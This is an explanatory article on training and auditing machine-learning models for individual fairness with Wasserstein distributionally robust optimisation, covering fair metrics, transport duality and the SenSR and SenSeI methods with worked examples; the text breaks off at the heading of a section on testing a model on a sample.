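# Training for individual fairness with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, compared with adversarial training and fairness penalties

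## What individual fairness asks, and the tools used to enforce it

Individual fairness requires a model that makes decisions about people to give similar outputs to those who are similar for the task at hand, whatever their race, gender or other protected traits. Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models that are fitted to past records and then applied to new cases. One way to make such a model fair is to train it on the population on which it performs worst, out of all those that could be produced by changing the people in the records slightly or by changing only traits that should not count. This method, called Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, borrows many of its techniques from work on protecting image classifiers against tampering.

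A field experiment on hiring shows the kind of treatment individual fairness forbids. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. The two groups therefore had similar qualifications on average. In each group, 72% of résumés listed a college degree, and mean experience differed by no more than a few weeks. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the others, a difference of about 50%. The economists estimated that a white-sounding name had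 the same effect on callbacks as eight extra years of experience.

No employer saw the same résumé under two names, so we can compare average callback rates but cannot identify the applicants who lost a callback. If a model replaces the recruiter, an auditor can test the effect of the name exactly by submitting a résumé, changing the name and submitting it again. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, write the decision rule as h, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none, and the change of name as T. Unfairness is then the probability that h(X) ≠ h(T(X)), the share of résumés X for which changing the name changes the decision. For any single decision rule, the gap in callback rates can understate this share but never exceed it, because callbacks lost by some applicants cancel out those gained by others.

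### The definition

Two résumés that differ only in the name are an easy case. Most pairs of people differ in several ways at once, some relevant to the decision and some not, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition that covers every pair. In the form that later papers use, a model h is individually fair if, for all people x₁ and x₂,

D(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂).

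Here h(x) is the model's output for person x, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The fair metric d measures how far apart two people are, counting only differences that matter for the task. The outputs for two people may differ by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a Lipschitz constant. The 2011 paper has no L, which amounts to setting it to 1 and choosing the scale of d to suit. Two people separated by a small d may still differ in race or gender, so Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, call such people "comparable" instead of similar.

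Dwork and colleagues let the model decide partly by chance, so h(x) is a set of probabilities over outcomes. For a yes-or-no loan decision, their simplest choice of D equals the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. With L = 1, two applicants at distance 0.05 may have chances of 70% and 75%, but not 70% and 80%, and two applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance. The randomness matters because a fixed cut-off gives the applicant just above it a 100% chance of approval and the applicant just below it a 0% chance, a difference of 1 however close the two applicants are.

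A model that gives everyone the same output meets the condition trivially, so the condition is only useful alongside some measure of how good the decisions are. Dwork and colleagues minimise the decision-maker's expected loss subject to the condition, and they show that a linear program can do this efficiently for a known, finite set of people. However, the program needs a constraint for each pair of people, which means nearly 12 million pairs for a file the size of the résumé experiment, and it doesn't specify how to treat anyone outside the set. It also needs the metric d. In their 2011 paper, Dwork and colleagues envisaged that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, with the public free to dispute it. The difficulty of agreeing on a metric is the main reason individual fairness remains rarer in practice than group fairness, according to *Trade-offs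 Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026).

That rival is group fairness, which compares averages across groups. Its most common version, statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. A model can pass this test and still be unfair to individuals. In an example from MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *SenSR* (2019), a lender gives women in California very high credit limits and all other women low ones, so that the average for women equals the average for men. A woman outside California may then get far less than a man with the same finances. A model can also fail statistical parity while treating similar people alike, as in this example based on a case in Dwork and colleagues. In a population of 100 people, 10 belong to a minority. Credit scores split the 100 into a low cluster, with 9 minority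 members and 9 others, and a high cluster with the remaining 82. If a lender offers the worse loan to everyone in the low cluster, 90% of the minority get it, compared with 10% of everyone else. To equalise those rates, the lender would have to treat people with similar scores differently.

### Ordinary training and adversarial training

A training set holds n records, each with a description x of a person and a label y, such as whether that person repaid a loan. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the records:

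minimise (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

A group that supplies 5% of the records carries 5% of the weight in this average, so a model can score well overall while doing badly on that group. Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up data set in which a large and a small group are separated along a direction that should be irrelevant. Logistic regression, a standard method that here draws a straight boundary between the two classes, tilts its boundary to fit the large group and misclassifies many people in the small one. The average also covers only recorded people, so it doesn't measure how the model would treat the same applicant under another name.

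Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from an ordinary one but makes the model fail. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to people. Random noise rarely does this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the changes are small but deliberately chosen to be the worst possible. Their method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. They attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many tiny shifts add up to a large change in output.

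Adversarial training trains a model on such inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows, which is to minimise the average of the highest loss an adversary can cause by altering each input within an allowed range. The adversary is an optimisation routine that alters the current inputs in each round to raise the loss. The training step then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered inputs, which keep their original labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. The method has improved since. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models score 27–64% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 82–94% on unaltered images, but they are still clearly less accurate on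 unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, SenSR grew out of a reading group on adversarial robustness, where its developers realised that they could treat a change of name on a résumé as an attack. Just as an attack on an image avoids changes a viewer would notice, an attack on a résumé should preserve everything a fair recruiter would weigh, but it can change anything else. To limit such an attack across a whole set of applicants, the method needs a measure of the distance between two populations.

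### Transport distance

Transport distance, also called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, is the lowest average cost of moving one population's members until it matches another. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the populations as two piles of sand and the distance as the lowest cost of shovelling one into the shape of the other.

Suppose one file holds three applicants with 2, 5 and 9 years of experience, and another holds three with 4, 5 and 10 years. The distance an applicant moves is the number of years of experience added or removed.

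| | to 4 years | to 5 years | to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 2 years | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| from 5 years | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| from 9 years | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The plan with the smallest total moves 2 to 4, 5 to 5 and 9 to 10, for a total of 3. Dividing by the three people gives a transport distance of 1. Moving 2 to 5 and 5 to 4 instead would raise the total to 5, and every other plan has a total of at least 11. If everyone in the first file had a white-sounding name and everyone in the second an African-American-sounding one, the distance would still be 1, because this metric ignores names. If the years of experience also matched, the distance would be 0. In symbols, the distance between populations P and Q is the minimum, over all plans π, of Σ π(x, x′) · d(x, x′), where π(x, x′) is the share of the population that the plan moves from x to x′.

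The transport distance also determines when individual fairness implies group fairness. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if d never exceeds 1, the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair model can produce between two groups equals the transport distance between them (with L = 1 and D as in the loan example). In the example of the 100 borrowers, if people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and people in different clusters are at distance 1, turning the minority's profile into the majority's means moving 80% of it to the other cluster. The transport distance is therefore 0.8, which equals the gap between 90% and 10%.

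### Training for the worst nearby population

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers the worst case over whole populations rather than single inputs. It chooses the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set, the collection of populations that training must guard against. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as combining the averages of classical statistics with the worst-case focus of robust optimisation, which can be too cautious when it treats every possible value alike. In the fairness methods, the ambiguity set is a ball containing all populations within transport distance ε (the radius) of the training data. In the three-person file with ε = 1, the adversary can change experience by up to three years in total. It may shift each person by one year or one person by three, and it may also change all the names, since name changes add nothing to the transport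 distance.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, compare this objective with two related methods for individual fairness. Adversarial training caps the distance that each person may move. Counterfactual training replaces each person with the worst of their "twins", versions of the same person with a different value of the sensitive attribute. The transport ball permits both kinds of change and limits only the average distance moved. Ehyaei and colleagues also note that a fair metric breaks an assumption behind many DRO theorems, that only identical points lie at distance zero. In standard DRO, a ball of radius zero contains only the data, so the method reduces to ordinary training. With a fair metric, the same ball also contains every population that differs from the data only in names.

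Much work on DRO builds the ambiguity set from a divergence, a measure that compares how much weight two populations give to the same records. With common divergences, such as Kullback–Leibler and χ², the adversary can count one applicant three times and another not at all, but it cannot add an applicant who is not in the observed data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes this a central objection. If the data contain no applicant with nine years of experience and an African-American-sounding name, reweighting cannot test how the model treats one. A few divergences, such as total variation, can admit new people, but they penalise adding a near neighbour of an existing applicant as much as adding someone completely different.

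Unlike a set built by reweighting existing records, a transport ball can include people who are not in the data. Yurochkin and colleagues stress that their adversary may move people to regions where the data hold no one, and so expose unequal treatment that the records alone would not reveal. The distances come from the fair metric, so the ball reflects a judgement about who is comparable with whom. Reweighting is still the natural tool for stopping training from neglecting small groups, because the existing records, differently weighted, are enough for that purpose. Hashimoto and colleagues used a χ² set to do this in 2018. Because a transport ball can include invented people, a badly chosen metric will fill it with comparisons that no fair-minded person would accept.

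Once training can find the comparable people whom a model treats worst, it can use them in two ways. SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), the method of Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, replaces the ordinary loss with a robust loss, the average loss on the worst population in the ball. SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), which Yurochkin and Sun introduced a year later, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a fairness penalty. It minimises L(h) + ρ · R(h), where L(h) is the ordinary average loss, R(h) is the largest average gap between the model's outputs for people and for their moved counterparts, and ρ is the weight on that gap. SenSR compares the model's output for the moved person with the original person's label, while SenSeI compares it with the model's output for the original person. A model that gives everyone the same score therefore has a fairness penalty of zero, though its robust loss may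 be high.

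## The fair metric: which differences between people cost nothing

SenSR and SenSeI both need a fair metric before training can start, and both usually take it from one family of formulas:

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′).

Here x and x′ are lists of numbers that describe two people, and Σ is a matrix of weights. If Σ is the identity matrix I, d is ordinary straight-line distance. Yurochkin and colleagues instead choose a projection, a matrix that removes the part of x − x′ lying in the sensitive subspace, so d measures only the length of what remains. With a single sensitive direction v of length 1, Σ = I − vvᵀ.

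Suppose each applicant has two features: a score for how strongly their name suggests a particular race, which is sensitive, and years of experience, which are relevant. The sensitive direction is v = (1, 0), so d is the difference in experience. Two applicants who differ by 6 on the name score and by 2 years of experience are 2 apart under d, but 6.3 apart in Euclidean distance.

Real sensitive directions usually mix several features, because relevant features can also be proxies for the trait. If the group with high name scores also tends to have more experience, for reasons unrelated to ability, the sensitive direction might be v = (0.8, 0.6). Under the fair metric, raising the name score by 4 and experience by 3 years then moves a person a distance of 0. Adding 5 years of experience alone moves them a distance of 4, not 5, because part of that change lies along v.

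Dwork and colleagues allow the distance d between two different people to be zero. In a footnote, they require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions and is zero between a person and themselves.

### Finding the sensitive directions

If some of the records include the protected trait, a classifier can supply the sensitive directions. Yurochkin and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the trait from the other features. Its weights form the direction along which the predicted odds of having the trait rise fastest, and they project that direction out of the metric. For Adult, a standard data set of about 45,000 people in which the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000, they combined the weights of a gender classifier with the gender and race features themselves, which gave three sensitive directions. Learning the metric requires the trait for only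 a small subset of people. Training and using the model don't require it at all, so a lender could learn the metric from a few customers who disclosed their race and never ask anyone else.

If nobody has recorded the trait, groups of comparable people can take its place. Suppose three applicants whom everyone considers equally qualified have the features (1, 4), (5, 7) and (9, 10). Subtracting their average, (5, 7), leaves (−4, −3), (0, 0) and (4, 3), which all lie along (0.8, 0.6). Since the three are equally qualified, differences along that direction should not count. In real data the centred points don't line up exactly, so singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the few directions along which they spread most. Yurochkin and colleagues describe this approach in an appendix, and *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin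 and colleagues, 2020) develops it under the name FACE.

FACE depends on the members of each group being comparable. If they also differ in relevant ways, the method treats some of those differences as sensitive, and more data of the same kind does not correct this. Mukherjee and colleagues bound this lasting error by 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the weakest sensitive variation within the groups to the strongest variation of any other kind. For r = 11 the bound is 0.1. For r = 2 it is 1, which guarantees nothing, because two projections can never differ by more than 1 on this scale.

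Names are a favourable case because few people would argue that a name should affect a decision. Mukherjee and colleagues ran FACE on 1,200 popular baby names from New York City, each represented by a word embedding, a list of numbers that captures how a word is used. They tested for ten known associations between groups of words. Three were harmless, such as flowers being closer than insects to pleasant words, and seven were unwanted, such as European-American names being closer than African-American ones to pleasant words. After they projected out 50 directions, five of the seven unwanted associations were no longer statistically significant, while all three harmless ones remained. Two earlier methods for removing bias from embeddings left all seven significant.

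An expert can also list the sensitive directions. Yurochkin and colleagues compared this approach with learning the directions from data, using a model that scores words as positive or negative. One version of SenSR used an expert's list of 94 names, and the other learned 50 directions from about 11,000 baby names. With ordinary training, the average scores of Caucasian and African-American names differed by 7.01. The learned directions cut this gap to 0.30 and the expert's list cut it to 0.11, but the researchers tested both versions on the same names that were in the expert's list. The learned directions did better on a pair of sentences unrelated to names, "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence with "Mexican". The gap between their scores was 4.10 with ordinary training, 1.11 with the expert's list and 0.23 with the learned directions, so a model trained with a short list can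 fit the listed examples too closely.

Some tasks have no obvious groups of comparable people, but judges may still be able to say whether two particular people are comparable. Mukherjee and colleagues' second method, EXPLORE, learns Σ from these yes-or-no answers. It assumes that a judge says yes with probability 2/(1 + exp(d²)), which is 100% at distance 0, 54% at d² = 1 and 9% at d² = 3. It then finds the Σ that makes the recorded answers most likely. EXPLORE extracts less from each example than FACE does, but it handles inconsistent judgements better.

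### Keeping the label fixed

The training records also contain labels, so the transport cost must cover them too. SenSR moves a record (x, y) to (x′, y′) at a cost of

c = d(x, x′)² if y = y′, and c = ∞ otherwise.

The infinite cost prevents the adversary from changing labels. Without it, the adversary could raise the loss of any accurate model by relabelling people, which would not show whether the model treats people unequally. Squaring the distance also penalises long moves disproportionately. In the earlier three-person file with ε = 1, the adversary could move one person by three years when the cost equalled the distance. With a squared cost, it can move one person by only 1.7 years, but it can still move all three by one year each instead.

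Keeping a person's label fixed when they are moved assumes that the label was right and would still be right after the move. This is reasonable if the label records whether someone repaid a loan and only the name changes, but less so if it records a recruiter's decision. Suppose 100 applicants with white-sounding names and 100 with African-American-sounding names are all equally qualified, and recruiters called back 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. A model trained normally with logarithmic loss would learn callback rates of 60% and 40%. Because changing a name adds no distance under the fair metric, the robust loss is lowest when the model gives everyone 50%. This removes the unequal treatment, but if 60% was the right rate, every applicant gets too low a score.

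Robust training does even less about bias involving features the metric counts as relevant. If recruiters undervalued graduates of certain colleges and the metric treats college as relevant, it places those graduates far from otherwise similar candidates, and the model can still reproduce the recruiters' preference. SenSeI's penalty avoids part of the problem because it doesn't use labels. In a made-up example by Yurochkin and Sun, the labels varied along a direction that should not have mattered, and a large enough ρ removed that variation from the model's decisions. However, SenSeI still fits the ordinary loss to the same labels.

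Biased labels can also enter the metric. Mukherjee and colleagues had no human judgements when they applied EXPLORE to Adult, so they defined two people as comparable if they had opposite genders and were in the same income bracket, and as incomparable if their brackets differed. By that rule, a woman paid $45,000 is not comparable with a man paid $55,000 for the same work.

### Counterfactual twins

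Ehyaei and colleagues derive the metric from a causal model, a set of equations that state how each feature depends on others. Their example has three features: gender G (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), education E and income I. The equations are

E = G + U_E and I = G + 2E + U_I,

where U_E and U_I stand for a person's own talents for study and for earning, which don't depend on gender. Take a man with E = 1 and I = 1. Solving the equations gives U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. His counterfactual twin is the woman with the same talents, and putting G = 0 into the equations gives her E = 0 and I = −2. If distance is the sum of the differences in education and income, the twins are 1 + 3 = 4 apart, although Ehyaei and colleagues count people as similar only if they are less than 0.1 apart. Leaving gender out of the metric does not help, because its effects remain in the other two features.

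Their *causally fair dissimilarity function* must put a person and their twin at distance zero. It must also move a person only a short distance when their non-sensitive features change by a small enough amount, with knock-on effects included. They prove that any such function that also obeys the triangle inequality depends only on the non-sensitive background terms, here U_E and U_I. The twins share both values, so their distance is 0. To illustrate the second condition, suppose the man's talent for study rises by 0.05. His education then rises by 0.05 and his income by 0.1, so the ordinary distance is 0.15 and he no longer counts as similar to his former self. The distance measured on the background terms is only 0.05.

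When the equations are linear, the causal metric is close to the projection metric. Every pair of twins in the example differs along the direction (1, 1, 3) in gender, education and income, and the causal metric counts movement along that direction as zero distance. FACE would find the same direction if it were given pairs of twins. The classifier method would not, because the features that best predict a trait are not necessarily the ones that the trait changes most. With plenty of data, a logistic regression that predicts gender in this model gives education a weight of −1 and income a weight of +1, because income relative to education is the best predictor of gender. Projecting out both that direction and gender leaves the twins 2.8 apart in straight-line distance, compared with 3.2 when only gender is removed.

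The causal metric depends on correct equations. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the background terms are independent and are added to each equation, and that no hidden factor influences two features. They acknowledge that the additive form may not suit all real data. For their tests, they fitted linear equations to Adult and to criminal records. The metric also involves a moral choice, since it treats the whole effect of gender on education as irrelevant. An employer who needs a trained engineer might agree that discrimination kept some women out of engineering school and still want to count the training.

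### Learning the metric from comparisons

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn Σ from answers to questions of the form "is person i more like j or k?", which are often easier to answer than "how far apart are i and j?" An earlier method, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), also needed some numerical answers and could not tolerate mistakes. Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the chance of a correct answer grows with the difference between the two squared distances. An expert picks j 73% of the time if d² is 1 for j and 2 for k, and 95% of the time if d² is 1 for j and 4 for k. Their algorithm first roughly estimates all the distances from the answers, then adjusts Σ step by step to make the answers more likely. They prove that the result approaches the true Σ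 as the numbers of people and steps grow.

To test this, they generated a random true metric for each data set, simulated experts' answers from it, learned a metric from the answers and trained a model on the learned metric with SenSeI. They then measured how much the model's loss rose, on average, when an adversary moved people short distances, expressed as a ratio where 1 means no rise. On the five data sets in the main text, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01, and it differed by at most 0.6% between the learned and true metrics. On a sixth, which covers crime rates in US communities, the ratios were 1.11 and 1.18, a difference of 6.2%.

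These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. A model that gives everyone the same output also scores exactly 1, and Olson and colleagues report no accuracy figures that would rule this out. They also measured the original definition of individual fairness, using the largest ratio of output difference to distance over all pairs. On credit card defaults this was 2.47 under the learned metric and 0.95 under the true one. They attribute such gaps to a maximum over many pairs being unstable, but the original definition's guarantee applies to exactly those extreme pairs. They also used an unrealistic number of answers, about 840,000 for 120 people, because they included each possible question with probability one half.

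Studies with real people are far smaller. Several use data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that US judges consult when deciding on bail. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), 43 undergraduates each looked at 50 pairs of defendants and judged whether both people in a pair deserved equal predictions. The training method enforced those judgements directly, without learning a metric. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), 10 annotators judged 500 pairs of defendants from each of two racial groups, using profiles that omitted race.

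*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) learned metrics from human answers. Twenty people who had served on juries each assessed the same 200 defendants. The learned metrics predicted which defendants a respondent would rate alike much better than ordinary distance did. However, the respondents judged how likely each defendant was to reoffend, not who deserved similar treatment, so the metrics reflect their predictions and any prejudice in them. The respondents also disagreed widely about bail. Of the defendants they each considered extremely likely to reoffend, one respondent would have granted bail to 76.5% and others to none.

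### The objection that no agreed metric exists

For most tasks nobody has agreed on a metric, and critics doubt that better methods of learning one can solve the problem. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that defining the metric would seem to require solving a hard problem of fairness. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the assumption that a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest using society's best available approximation. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that this wording hides the difficulty, because people hold conflicting but defensible views of what makes two people similar.

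Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that deciding which differences are relevant already requires moral judgements about fairness, so individual fairness cannot define fairness and is only one tool among several. He also argues that some tasks may have no metric, because the values involved cannot be placed on a common scale. His evidence is that some hard choices stay hard after a small improvement to one option. If the two options had been equal in value, any improvement would have settled the choice.

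Mukherjee and colleagues reply that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and that a metric can at least encode what they agree on. This is convincing for names on résumés, but less so for bail, where Wang and colleagues' respondents differed so much. Learning methods can turn judgements into a matrix and average out careless answers, but they cannot determine whose judgements to use. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which asks crowdworkers whether a model should treat two sentences alike, settles disagreements in its evaluation by majority vote, so a minority's view has no effect on the result.

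In practice, the projection metric requires less agreement than the objection implies. It weights all features equally outside the sensitive subspace, so in Adult one standard deviation of age counts as much as one of education. Nobody has defended that weighting, but it matters little when the radius is small. Yurochkin and colleagues used ε = 0.001 on Adult, which lets the adversary move everyone by only about 0.03 standard deviations in relevant features, but without limit within the sensitive subspace. At that radius, people don't need to agree on how many years of education offset a year of age. They still have to agree on which differences the metric should ignore, and for a proxy such as education, that is a moral question data cannot settle.

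## The worst case within a transport ball

Once an auditor has a metric and a radius, the next task is to find the population in the transport ball on which a model performs worst. Yurochkin and colleagues describe an auditor who holds n records and wants to check a finished model h. The auditor's problem is to

maximise the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over P, subject to W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε.

Pₙ is the recorded population, P is any other population, and W is the transport distance with the squared cost from the previous section. The radius ε therefore limits the average squared distance moved. If the auditor can raise the average loss sharply when ε is small, the model treats comparable people differently.

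The problem looks intractable because the unknown is a whole population. The auditor may move each person anywhere in feature space, or split their weight among several points, so no finite list of numbers can describe every candidate population. The auditor also cannot choose each person's move independently, because moving one person farther leaves less of the shared budget for the others. Allowing only K possible people turns the problem into a linear program, but it has K² unknowns, which is a million when K is 1,000.

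### From a budget to a price

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, solved a general form of this problem. They wanted to bound quantities such as an insurer's chance of ruin when the underlying probability model might be slightly wrong. By their duality theorem, the worst-case loss equals the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λε + (1/n) Σᵢ maxₓ [ℓ(h(x), yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)²].

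The auditor now searches over a single number, the dual variable λ, and solves a separate maximisation for each person. The formula replaces the cap on total movement with a penalty of λ for each unit of squared distance, so the auditor can move anyone any distance.

One half of the theorem, that every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst case, has a short proof. For any population within the budget, the average moving cost is at most ε, so adding λ(ε − average cost) to the average loss cannot lower it. The result equals λε plus the average of each person's loss minus λ times their moving cost. Each person's term is at most its maximum over all the points they could be moved to, so λε plus the average of these maxima bounds the worst case. The other half, that the smallest of these bounds equals the worst case, is harder to prove.

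Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the harder half by treating the worst-case loss as a function of the radius ε. The function never falls as ε grows, and it is concave, so each equal increase in the radius adds no more loss than the one before. Tangent lines determine a concave curve, and the dual variable λ is the slope of the tangent at ε, which is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius. If λ is positive, the worst-case population lies at the edge of the ball. If λ is zero, the radius is already large enough to move everyone to where the loss is highest, so increasing it would add no loss.

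The multiplier λ also determines which applicants the auditor moves. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the model decides correctly on four applicants. The smallest transport costs that would make it err on them are 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. The auditor moves an applicant if the transport cost is less than 1/λ. With ε = 0.01, the total transport cost for four people can be at most 0.04, which allows exactly the first three moves, so the worst-case error rate is 75%. Any λ between 5 and 33 selects these three moves. If the third move had a transport cost of 0.06 instead, the auditor could move only half of that applicant's weight in the population, and the other half would stay in place.

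### A worked audit

A model scores people by x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is a sensitive feature between −1 and 1 and x₂ is a relevant feature. The loss is −y times the score. Moving a person from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁′, x₂′) has transport cost (x₂ − x₂′)², so changing only x₁ has zero transport cost. The data contain one person, at (1, 0), with label y = 1. Their score is 1 and their loss is −1.

At ε = 0, the auditor cannot change x₂ but can still move x₁ from 1 to −1, which lowers the score to −1 and raises the loss to 1. At ε = 0.01, the auditor can also lower x₂ by 0.1, because 0.1² = 0.01. This moves the person to (−1, −0.1), with a score of −1.2 and a loss of 1.2. Splitting the person between several points would not raise the loss further, because the loss grows in proportion to the change in x₂, while ε limits the average squared change.

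The dual gives the same answer. For a given λ, the auditor's best choice is to set x₁ to −1 and x₂ to −1/λ. The change in x₂ raises the loss by 2/λ and the transport penalty by 1/λ, so the formula becomes 0.01λ + 1 + 1/λ.

| Price λ | Change in x₂ | Squared distance moved | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.25 |

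The minimum is 1.2, at λ = 10. At λ = 5 the auditor exceeds the budget of 0.01, and at λ = 20 most of the budget goes unused. For a general radius ε, the worst-case loss is 1 + 2√ε. Its slope at ε = 0.01 is 10, which equals the optimal dual variable λ.

The free change in x₁ accounts for 2 of the total rise of 2.2 in the loss, and the budget accounts for the other 0.2. A ball of radius zero still contains every shift along the sensitive directions, so the audit covers those shifts even when ε is zero. If the transport cost were ordinary squared distance in both features, the worst-case loss would be −1 at radius zero and only about −0.78 at ε = 0.01.

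The other 0.2 comes from the model's ordinary response to x₂, a relevant feature. A fair model with score 2x₂, which puts no weight on x₁, would have the same 0.2 rise in loss at ε = 0.01 but no rise at radius zero. An audit at radius zero therefore isolates the effect of the sensitive feature, while a larger radius also includes the response to x₂.

A zero-radius audit can fail if the metric is slightly wrong. Suppose the metric gives x₁ a tiny weight instead of zero, so that the cost is 0.001(x₁ − x₁′)² + (x₂ − x₂′)². At ε = 0 the auditor can no longer move the person, and the worst-case loss drops from 1 to −1. At ε = 0.01, moving x₁ all the way costs only 0.004, and the worst-case loss is still about 1.15. A small positive radius therefore protects the audit against small errors in the metric.

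Blanchet and Murthy's duality proof, like some others, does not cover fair metrics, because it assumes that moving between two different records never has zero cost. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers them, because it requires only that the cost from a record to itself is zero and that a technical condition holds, which it does for any finite set of records. Ehyaei and colleagues also present a duality theorem for their causal metric.

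Even in Zhang and colleagues' version, the formula can fail at a radius of exactly zero. In their example, everyone is at 0, the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and the transport cost is ordinary distance. Any positive radius allows a tiny move away from 0, so the worst case is 1. At radius zero the true worst case is 0, but the formula still gives 1. In the worked audit, the formula gives the right value at radius zero, but only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. An auditor who wants a zero-radius result should therefore compute it directly.

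### What the unfair map shows

The separate maximisations also produce a destination for each person. Yurochkin and colleagues call the rule that assigns these destinations the unfair map:

T(xᵢ) = the x that maximises ℓ(h(x), yᵢ) − λ d(x, xᵢ)².

The map sends each person to the comparable person on whom the model does worst, after allowing for the transport cost. In the worked audit it sends (1, 0) to (−1, −0.1). If each person has only one such destination, moving everyone to theirs produces the worst-case population. The auditor learns the size of the worst-case loss, which people the model treats unequally, and which changes affect their treatment. In Yurochkin and colleagues' made-up data with a large and a small group, the map moves people in the small group towards the large one along the sensitive direction and barely changes their other feature.

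Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, examined such a map on the COMPAS data. They trained a logistic regression to predict reoffending on 70% of the records and audited it on the rest. Their metric put people who differed only in race or gender at distance zero and all other pairs at infinity. The audit could therefore change only race and gender, so its result was the same at any finite radius, including zero.

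Among people over 45 whom the model had correctly predicted to reoffend, the map turned 31 black men and 19 white men into women, nearly all of them white, whom the model would have wrongly predicted not to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the map turned young white men, young white women and black women into black men, whom the model would have wrongly predicted to reoffend. The audit found no unequal treatment of people aged 25 to 45 or of those with one to three prior crimes. An auditor could pass these findings to the model's developer without disclosing anyone's record.

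### Distributionally robust fairness

Yurochkin and colleagues turn the auditor's problem into a definition of fairness. A model is (ε, δ)-distributionally robustly fair if its average loss on the worst population within radius ε is at most δ. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) restate this definition in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, but they subtract the average loss on the original data, so that δ limits the rise in loss instead of its level. Yurochkin and colleagues also use the rise in loss in their theoretical results.

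The two versions can give different results. A model that gives every applicant a 50% chance has a logarithmic loss of 0.69 wherever the auditor moves people. It fails the first version at δ = 0.5, but it passes the second for any δ because its loss never rises.

Both versions use the training label, as SenSR's robust loss does, whereas Dwork and colleagues' condition compares two people's outputs. A model therefore has to be accurate, as well as treat people equally, to do well on the first version. The second version can miss unequal treatment. Suppose all the audit records come from applicants with African-American-sounding names who repaid their loans, and the model refuses every one of them but would accept each under a white-sounding name. All its decisions are wrong, so no move can add an error, and the rise is zero even though the name determines every decision. The first version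 gives an error rate of 100%, but it would give the same result for a model that refused everyone regardless of name.

The definition also differs from Dwork and colleagues' condition in limiting an average rather than applying to every pair of people. If moving one person in a dataset of 1,000 raises their loss by 5 and nobody else's loss changes, the average rises by only 0.005, so the model passes if the average is allowed to rise by 0.01. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audit detects only aggregate violations, but limiting the average gives them a problem they can solve efficiently and a form of fairness that carries over from the sample to new people.

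### Testing a model on a sample

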